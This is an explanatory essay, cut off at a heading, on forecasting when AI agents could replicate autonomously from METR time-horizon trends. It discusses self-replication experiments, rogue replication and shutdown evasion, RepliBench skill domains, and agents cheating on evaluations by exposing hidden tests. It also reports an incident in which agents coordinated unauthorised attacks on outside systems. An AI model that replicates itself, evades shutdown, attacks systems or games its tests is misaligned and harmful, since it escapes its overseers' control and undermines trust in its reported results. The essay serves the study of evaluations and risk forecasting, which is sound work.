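# Forecasting when AI agents could replicate autonomously, from the growth in the length of tasks they complete

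## What is being forecast

An AI agent is a language model joined to an ordinary program that lets it act. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes the arrangement as a loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, the model writes its next action, and the program carries it out, for example by running a command or opening a web page. The result goes into the next prompt. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and developers of open-weight models publish the file online. Copying an agent therefore means moving files to another computer and getting them to run there. Since at least 2023, researchers have asked when agents will be able to copy themselves, obtain the computing power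 to do so, and keep running without human help.

Many recent forecasts start from the 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to agents. They used a fitted curve to estimate each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes people one minute. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the conversion rules worked out from example files, takes them 56 minutes. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trades so that it runs on graphics processors, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up.

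Time horizons are measured in human working time. An agent with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour. The figure does not mean that the agent can work unattended for an hour on any task.

In their opening paragraph, Kwa and colleagues list self-replication outside human control among the dangerous things a sufficiently capable AI could do, as a reason for measuring capability. However, they project only horizons on software tasks, which would pass one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continues, and they give no date for replication. A forecaster who takes one from their trend assumes that an agent able to do that many hours of software work can also replicate, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

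### Four events under one name

The ability to replicate autonomously has several names in the literature. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, list METR's "autonomous replication and adaptation", OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation", and find that all of them include self-replication as a core ability. The definitions vary in strictness. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, require only that a model can independently create and maintain copies of itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines and without human supervision.

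Autonomous replication is the usual general term for an AI agent making working copies of itself without human help. It covers at least four different events, which differ mainly in how much of what the agent needs is provided to it.

| Event | What counts as success | What the agent is spared |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted copying | A working copy of the model and its agent program runs on a machine that someone has provided | Finding a machine, paying for it or getting into it |
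| Spread between machines | A copy runs on a machine that nobody gave the agent, and this copy can make another | Earning money; surviving for long |
| Self-sustaining operation | The agent obtains the money and computing power it runs on and stays in operation for a long period | Hiding from people who want to stop it |
| Rogue replication | The agent acquires and keeps its resources independently of humans, and evades shutdown | Nothing |

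Pan and colleagues reported the best-known case of assisted copying. Their agent ran on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B and had direct access to the target. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that it succeeded in 70% of attempts. To copy itself this way, an agent must move the files, install the software that serves the model, start it, and check that the copy replies.

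Even at this modest level, a forecaster has to decide what "itself" covers. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post of March 2026, describes agents that have far less to copy. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, gets its individual character from about 50 kilobytes of text, which it can upload in about a second, and it can call a commercial model over the internet for everything else. The copy then depends on a model provider, which can refuse to serve it, although the agent may be able to switch to another. Air and colleagues had a related problem when they tested commercial models. An agent running on Claude or GPT has no access to its own weights, so they had it install a Qwen model instead. This requires nearly all the skills of self-replication, but it leaves a different model running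 on the other machine.

To test spread between machines, Air and colleagues set up target computers with deliberate weaknesses and told the agent to break in and install a working copy of itself. They counted a run as a success once the copy answered requests. They treated chain replication, in which the copy goes on to attack another machine, as a separate and stricter test. The stricter test is the one that fits the event in the table, because the spread stops if a copy cannot make further copies.

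In their records, the success rate also depends on which step counts as success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the task in 37 runs. It gained full control of the target in all 37, copied the weights across in 32 (86%) and started the server software in 26 (70%), but the copy responded in only 6 (16%). None of these figures is a rate of chain replication.

The idea of self-sustaining operation goes back to the 2023 work by Kinniment and colleagues. They considered an AI system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation to the extent that it could make money (by freelance work or cybercrime, for instance), use it to buy computing power, install its own weights and agent program on new systems and improve them, and notice when a strategy was failing and try another. They left out the ability to escape the developer's control because weights may leak or be stolen, and they wanted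 a threshold that would still be useful in that case.

None of this specifies how long "a long period" is. *Personality self-replicators* suggests a week as a test of whether an agent can keep itself running. A month or a year would be as defensible, and the forecast date would depend on which is chosen.

### Copying and growing

An agent that can copy itself does not yet make a growing population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work this out with a model borrowed from the study of animal numbers. Let N be the number of active agents and τ the average duration of one attempt to add more. Let q be the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, κ the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ the fraction of existing agents lost over the same interval, because their money runs out or someone shuts them down. If each agent works alone, then

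τ · dN/dt = N (κq − μ)

and the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each agent makes one attempt a week, each success adds three agents, and 40% of agents disappear every week. The critical success rate is then 0.4/3, or about 13%. At a success rate of 10%, agents still copy themselves, but their number falls by about 10% a week. At 15%, their number grows by about 5% a week and doubles in 14 weeks. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart by watching a single agent.

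Crawley and Tanaka then let the agents cooperate, so that the chance of success rises with their number, N. The population grows if it is above a critical size and dies out if it is below it, even though no individual agent has become more capable. They present this as a toy theory, with a constant rate of loss and no shortage of machines to occupy, and it makes no predictions about real agents. But it shows how any forecast based on time horizons could miss this threshold, because METR measures horizons on one agent at a time. The number of cooperating agents could cross the threshold while the horizon stayed the same.

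### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR introduced rogue replication as a threat model in November 2024. Air and colleagues summarise it as a distinct class of threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR restated it as an agent's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. METR counts this as one of two precursors to a significant risk of AI takeover. The other is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise sets off rapid growth in capability. METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low if AI systems can do neither, though it accepts there may be other routes.

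Rogue replication differs from self-sustaining operation in that people are trying to stop the agent. An agent that pays its own bills but can still be shut down by its owner is only self-sustaining. A rogue agent has to get past fraud-prevention teams and the police, and METR expects this to take significant robustness and reliability at operations much more complex than those in METR's benchmark tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also makes authorisation part of the distinction, with the population of agents continuing to run on nobody's behalf after the task it was deployed for has ended.

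The forecast also depends on the kind of model the agent is built on. Air and colleagues note that a rogue agent built on a frontier model would have to get its weights out of the developer's systems, or recreate them, and might then need specialised hardware to run them. An agent built on an open-weight model would not have to do the first of these, because its weights are already public. But forecasters usually extend the trend for the best models, most of which are closed. A forecast about open-weight agents needs to use the trend for open-weight models, or at least allow for how far they lag behind the best models.

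Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate (capability) from the tendency to attempt it (propensity). They cite the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although measured capability had risen steeply. A time horizon is evidence only of capability, so a forecast based on it gives the date from which agents could replicate, whether on their own initiative or because a person told them to.

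Air and colleagues use company policies to show that developers now give the threat less priority. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first made autonomous replication a threshold for stronger safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. A forecaster can hardly count on either company to announce that a model can replicate autonomously.

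### Why the forecast has to name its event

Whether the forecast "AI agents will replicate autonomously by 2025" has come true depends on whether it means assisted copying or rogue replication. An agent that Pan and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-32B copies itself onto a machine with direct access seven times in ten, so the forecast has come true for assisted copying. In November 2025 METR judged, after examining a much stronger model, that even the agents OpenAI might develop over the following six months, if they stayed on trend, were unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources that rogue replication requires. On that judgement, the Qwen agent falls far short of rogue replication.

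Evidence reviews have the same problem. Uuk and colleagues assessed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found two relevant to autonomous replication. One gave weak evidence that models have the capability, and the other gave weak evidence that they don't. They rated the property "Speculative", their label for very poor or contradictory evidence. Two studies can disagree like this without either being wrong if their agents faced different obstacles.

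Some forecasts are better specified, with both an event and a date. In the *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independent author's variation on the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, "rogue AIs" emerge and proliferate from mid-2026. The timeline describes these as self-replicating systems that operate without human oversight. People could still disagree about whether the event had happened, as an incident from the summer of 2026 shows. OpenAI's agents used a message board inside the company's own infrastructure to share what they had learned about security weaknesses and to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Crawley and Tanaka treat this as agents recruiting other agents that were already running, which their model counts as population growth. Recruitment does not count under the definitions that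 require a new replica on another machine. Rogue replication would have required the agents to have resources of their own, and Crawley and Tanaka's account mentions none.

A forecast that two people could score the same way might read: "By the end of 2027, an agent on an open-weight model will have paid for its own computing power for ninety days while its hosting companies were trying to remove it." Changing the kind of model, the source of funds, the duration or the opposition would change the date.

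### The skills involved

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025, gives the most detailed breakdown of what an agent must be able to do. AISI adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an outcome and works backwards through everything it depends on, until each branch ended in something testable. The result, as Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, describe it, is 86 tasks in four domains:

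- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies. In one test the agent signs up for a cloud-computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks. Another confronts it with the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers.
- Obtaining weights: extracting the model's own weights from a controlled environment. The tests vary the strength of the security around them.
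- Replicating onto compute: getting a copy to run on a new system. The hardest version asks whether the copy can then do the same thing again, which is also what separates spread between machines from a single transfer.
- Persistence: keeping access to the new machines and staying out of human control for extended periods. One task is to set up a system for directing a whole network of machines.

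An agent needs only some of the capabilities on this list for the milder events. Assisted copying requires little beyond the third domain, and an agent running on an open-weight model can skip most of the second. Rogue replication requires the full persistence capability, and Black and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 had particular difficulty setting up robust and persistent deployments.

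According to AISI, a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do all of them may still fail to put them together. Part of the reason is that the risk of failure accumulates across stages. If failures are independent, an agent that completes each of four stages 80% of the time completes all four 41% of the time. At 50% per stage, the success rate that defines the usual time horizon, it completes all four 6% of the time. Real agents can improve these odds by retrying a failed stage, but some failures, such as a closed account or an alerted administrator, make the next attempt harder.

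### Three inputs

Every forecast of replication based on time horizons has three parts, whether or not the forecaster states them. The first is a measured trend, made up of the best agents' current horizon and its doubling time. The second is the required horizon, the length of task an agent must be able to handle before the chosen event becomes feasible. The third is a claim that ability on benchmark tasks carries over to the world in which the agent would have to operate.

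METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max follows this pattern. METR first checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, extended the trend by six months, and then compared the projected ability with what it thought its threat models would require. For that comparison, it drew on its experience of how earlier agents had performed outside the laboratory.

Suppose that agents have a measured horizon of 3 hours and the event requires 48. The horizon must double four times, which would take 28 months with a doubling time of seven months, or 16 months with a doubling time of four. Now suppose that agents' horizon outside the benchmark is only a quarter of their measured horizon. The measured horizon would then have to reach 192 hours, which takes two more doublings and moves the forecast to 42 or 24 months away, even though the measured trend is the same. A forecaster who knows the doubling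 time exactly can still be wrong by years, because the horizon the event requires and the gap between benchmark and real-world performance are largely matters of judgement.

It is also unclear whether the error would make a forecast too early or too late. METR has found that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in practice, which would make a date taken straight from the trend too early. Uuk and colleagues warn that evaluators may instead underestimate the real risk, because the studies they reviewed may not generalise. Their review covers replication and seven other properties, and none of its 19 studies scored high on external validity,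 the degree to which findings hold outside the test.

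## Measuring the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues set out METR's procedure in 2025. METR still broadly follows it but has since changed the tasks, the software that runs them and part of the statistics, so two horizons published a year apart may not be on the same scale.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest are 66 single-step tasks they wrote themselves, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take people 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the agent has to pick out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, for example, takes nine minutes. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, each with a fixed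 rating of eight hours. The very short tasks are necessary for measuring old models. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds, which only tasks of roughly that length can measure.

METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 HCAST tasks without human times, Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates.

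Other choices at this stage would have raised or lowered every horizon. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would have increased the task times by about 25%. Counting a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would also have increased them, while timing faster people, such as the best engineers at AI companies, would have reduced them. The professionals also started each task without knowing the project. METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. These choices have little effect on the trend, provided that METR makes the same ones every time.

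### From attempts to a horizon

In the 2025 work, each agent attempted each task about eight times; METR now has each agent make six attempts. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a score, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark at the human level. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Each task now has a human time and a success rate for the agent. Kwa and colleagues summarise these results with a logistic curve:

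p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is how long the task takes a human. Each agent has its own h and β, chosen to best fit its passes and fails. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks come in families of close variants, and the fit gives each member of a large family less weight.

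The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of each test question from the answers people give. But Kwa and colleagues assume that the time a task takes humans captures its difficulty, rather than estimating difficulty from the agents' results.

The curve is easier to work with as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

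p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 110 minutes, the 2025 paper's figure for OpenAI's o3, and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, at 22 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so 5^β = 4 and β = ln 4/ln 5, or about 0.86. On an eight-hour task, h/t is 110/480, or 0.23. Raising this to the power 0.86 gives odds of 0.28, which is a 22% chance of success. The same calculation gives 63% for a one-hour task and 98% for a one-minute task.

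An agent with a horizon of under two hours should therefore complete about a fifth of eight-hour tasks. That figure is an average over very different tasks, so five tries at any given eight-hour task won't necessarily be likely to produce a success. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Whether an agent could eventually replicate by trying repeatedly therefore depends on whether replication is a task it always fails or one it sometimes completes, and the horizon doesn't measure that.

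The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which is h(1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. The fit has only two numbers, h and β, so the 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. METR points out that getting better at the hardest tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve.

The formula's estimates are not useful at very high success rates. For the agent in the example, it gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR thinks a real measurement would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If mistakes in the tests made 2% of the tasks impossible, every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. This is a problem for forecasts of replication, because some stages of replication may allow very few mistakes.

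### The trend in the 2025 paper

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. To get the interval, they recalculated the trend 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of task families, tasks and runs.

The first and last models in the series give a rough check on the doubling time. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. This is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, so the horizon doubled about every six months. The line fitted to all the models gives slightly slower growth.

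At an 80% success rate, the horizons were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the line than in the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, and if the suite happens to contain easy ones, every model's measured horizon will be too long. If every measured horizon is twice the true one, the line sits one doubling too high, but its slope is still correct. A forecast of when models will reach a particular horizon would then be too early by one doubling time, or about seven months at the 2025 rate.

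There was already some evidence that the trend had sped up. o3 lay further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and the figures since

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the description was confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source program from AISI. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured and refitted the trend.

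| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the original values for the three oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, the trend is faster in later periods. It is also faster on the new suite than on the original for the same period, which has nothing to do with progress in AI. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time of 89 days therefore partly reflects the choice of tasks. It should be compared only with the original suite's 109 days, not with the 207 days from the 2025 paper, which also cover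 a different period. Which growth rate to assume for the future is a separate question that belongs to projecting a date.

Estimates for a single model also vary. o3's horizon was about 110 minutes in the paper and 94 minutes in METR's later table for the original suite. METR got 78 minutes when it ran the original tasks in Inspect, and 121 minutes on the new suite. All four values fall within METR's 95% interval for the new suite, 74 to 201 minutes, though 78 is near the lower end.

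In March, METR corrected an error in its fitting program. The program had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat, as METR (2026) explains in a study of how its modelling assumptions affect the results. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the error had inflated their horizons. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier ones. The January figures, including the doubling times in the table above, predate this correction.

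The best-known measurements therefore fall into three groups:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite and fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min | Original suite |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min – 5 h 50 min | Original suite |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.1, before correction |
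| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | – | 1.1, after correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 1.1, after correction |

GPT-5 appears twice to show how comparing values from different task suites can mislead. On the original suite, where METR measured both models, the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is slightly ahead of GPT-5. Someone who compared its 2 hours 42 minutes with GPT-5's newer value of 3 hours 34 minutes would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's agents had got worse.

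The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is a lower bound, unlike the other figures. When METR added it in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. A trend line fitted to it as an ordinary data point will probably be too flat at the end.

In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results for public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds far longer tasks than the original suite had, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but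 models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Going by what happened in January, the new tasks may well change both the horizons and the doubling time, so a forecaster shouldn't add horizons from the November tasks to the table above unless the same models were tested on both suites.

A doubling of the time horizon may also not reflect the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes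 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Leading models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their position on the scale may explain some of the rapid growth since 2023, but it can't explain all of it. The horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days, and all of this growth was above the flat stretch. However, the comparison mixes values from before and after the March correction, and the twelve-hour figure is close to the limit of what the suite can measure.

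### Where the suite runs out

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than an agent's horizon to measure it, including many that the agent fails. By early 2026, few such failures were left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours, as nearly saturated. This shortage had been developing for some time. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the 2025 data, counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models had then reached. The post also warns that the topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, possibly without intending to.

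In November 2025, as part of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to find out how long a horizon the original suite could measure. It built a "composite" agent by taking the best real agent's results on each task. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes once METR removed seven tasks it suspected were faulty. METR used the result as a lower bound on the longest horizon it could legitimately measure. The composite's performance is inflated because it uses the luckiest agent on each task, chosen after the results are in, and may include some cheating. METR doubted that any real agent with one attempt per task could come close to it.

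Less than four months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. This figure comes from the enlarged suite, which has more long tasks, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. In the composite test, removing seven of 170 tasks moved the result by more than five hours, so any value in this range should be treated with caution.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR later compared estimates with measured times and judged that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks are among the longest only because somebody overestimated them, so the longest tasks are on average shorter than their labels, and the horizon of an agent that completes them is overstated. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra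 noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and working backwards to estimate what they would be without the original errors. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR stresses that the uncertainty is very large.

Near the ceiling, the estimated horizon also depends on the agent's results on very short tasks. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a strong agent fails a few of them, the curve has to flatten to fit those failures, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. With no tasks longer than 30 hours, there is little data on long tasks to limit this effect.

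The same problem distorts the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon is about ten times as long, compared with four to six times for the models of 2025. In the altered record, the 80% horizon was over two hours and the ratio was between four and five, within the 2025 range. The higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that agents have become less reliable relative to their 50% horizon. METR also found that fitting one shared slope to all models predicted unseen results better than fitting a separate slope to each, which suggests that differences between models in this ratio are mostly noise.

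A few tasks can change the estimate just as much. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the RE-Bench tasks. The model succeeded every time on one of them, where its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate because the model is particularly good at problems of this kind.

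Faulty tasks, by contrast, lower the measured horizon, because even a perfect agent fails a task that requires something its environment doesn't provide. When METR reviewed failed runs of an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks with such problems. Excluding them raised the model's horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models stayed the same. METR adds that checking only the failures is biased, because it can only raise the score.

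The difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 38 minutes is about two thirds of a doubling. At four months per doubling, that moves a forecast date by less than three months, which is small compared with the disagreement over what replication requires. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It found that most reasonable changes to the statistical analysis leave the estimates within the published intervals.

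### When agents cheat

Cheating can have a much larger effect than any of these. METR counts it as cheating when an agent raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. METR normally marks such attempts as failures.

METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14 runs, only about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR concluded that how it scored these runs did not affect its risk assessment.

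The estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June 2026 on Time Horizon 1.1, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent program. In some tasks the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

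METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, which fits the lowest figure better than the others. But the spread is large for forecasting, because the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

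Neither way of scoring is obviously right for a forecast of replication. Counting a stolen answer as a success overstates an agent's ability at long software projects, because the agent hasn't shown that it could do the work. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Finding hidden files is also useful to an agent that is trying to spread between machines, but that ability is better tested directly than inferred from a time horizon. METR also suspects that the wording of the prompt and the task instructions affects how often a model cheats, in which case the amount of cheating depends partly on the test.

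### What to record

A forecaster using a METR time horizon should record the suite version, whether the value dates from before or after March 2026, the success rate, the interval, and how METR treated cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the entry would be: "Time Horizon 1.1, after correction; 50% success; 11.3 hours, interval 5 to 40 hours; cheating counted as failure; METR does not consider it robust."

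The forecast should then include the interval as well as the central value. An interval of 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings, so at four months per doubling, the starting point alone makes the forecast date uncertain by a year. When two models are tested on the same suite, it is clearer which is ahead than their separate intervals suggest, because an easy or hard set of tasks affects both. METR still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

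The choice of agent program may also affect the estimate. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with its usual program, but at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex program on a somewhat different set of tasks.

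## Estimating the horizon that replication requires

The required horizon is the least supported part of the forecast. METR's measurements show how long a task agents can complete, but the forecaster still has to decide how long a task replication is, with little evidence to go on. Any figure rests on four assumptions:

- human working time can express the size of the job;
- the job is about as hard for agents as other tasks that take people the same time;
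- agents' results on software tasks carry over to the rest of the work;
- the forecaster knows how often an agent has to succeed.

### Putting a human time on replication

Parts of replication are ordinary engineering, and an engineer can estimate how long they take. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimates that an expert would need more than 20 hours to set up a language model on servers so that it keeps running when hardware fails. This was a hypothetical task that nobody had built or timed, and METR warns that some versions might take less time.

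Staying in operation is harder to express in hours. Time horizons count only the work, and surviving for ninety days could take an hour of work a week or amount to a full-time job, depending on how hard people are trying to remove the agent. METR describes a similar problem with very long horizons. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's job entirely alone, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. The task suite can't show which is true, because none of its tasks involve interacting with a person.

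The time also depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and regular maintainers took to fix problems in METR's own code. On the four problems that both groups attempted, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. Agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A forecaster should therefore use the time of a skilled person who is new to the job. Suppose an engineer who runs model servers every day could finish the work in eight hours, while a newcomer might need 40 to 144 hours. Using the expert's time would make the required horizon two to four doublings too short, and the forecast 9 to 17 months too early at four months per doubling.

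METR's task lengths leave out failed attempts, and Kwa and colleagues think this makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Rogue replication could be an extreme case. If nine out of ten skilled people who tried to keep an illegal operation running were caught, the tenth person's working hours would be a poor measure of how hard it was.

### Whether difficulty follows time

Human time predicts difficulty well within METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounts for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success rates. It works less well elsewhere. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should reflect the hours they take. But METR notes that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and it has no explanation for this.

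Replication also differs from the suite's tasks in ways that probably make it harder than a suite task of the same length. According to Kwa and colleagues, none of their tasks involve other autonomous agents, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and very few tasks can be ruined by a single mistake. They included few such tasks partly to save money, because people need more attempts to complete them. A rogue agent would face people who react to what it does, and it could permanently lose an account through one mistake.

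### Software tasks as a stand-in

Agents' horizons vary widely between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

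If the ratio for visual computer use still held, an agent with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on work that required looking at a screen. That might be long enough to open an account on a website, but probably not to run a business through one. An agent that could rent servers and receive payments entirely through text commands would avoid most of this problem. The required horizon therefore depends on the route the agent takes, and a forecaster who allows several routes should use the easiest.

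### The longest stage or the whole chain

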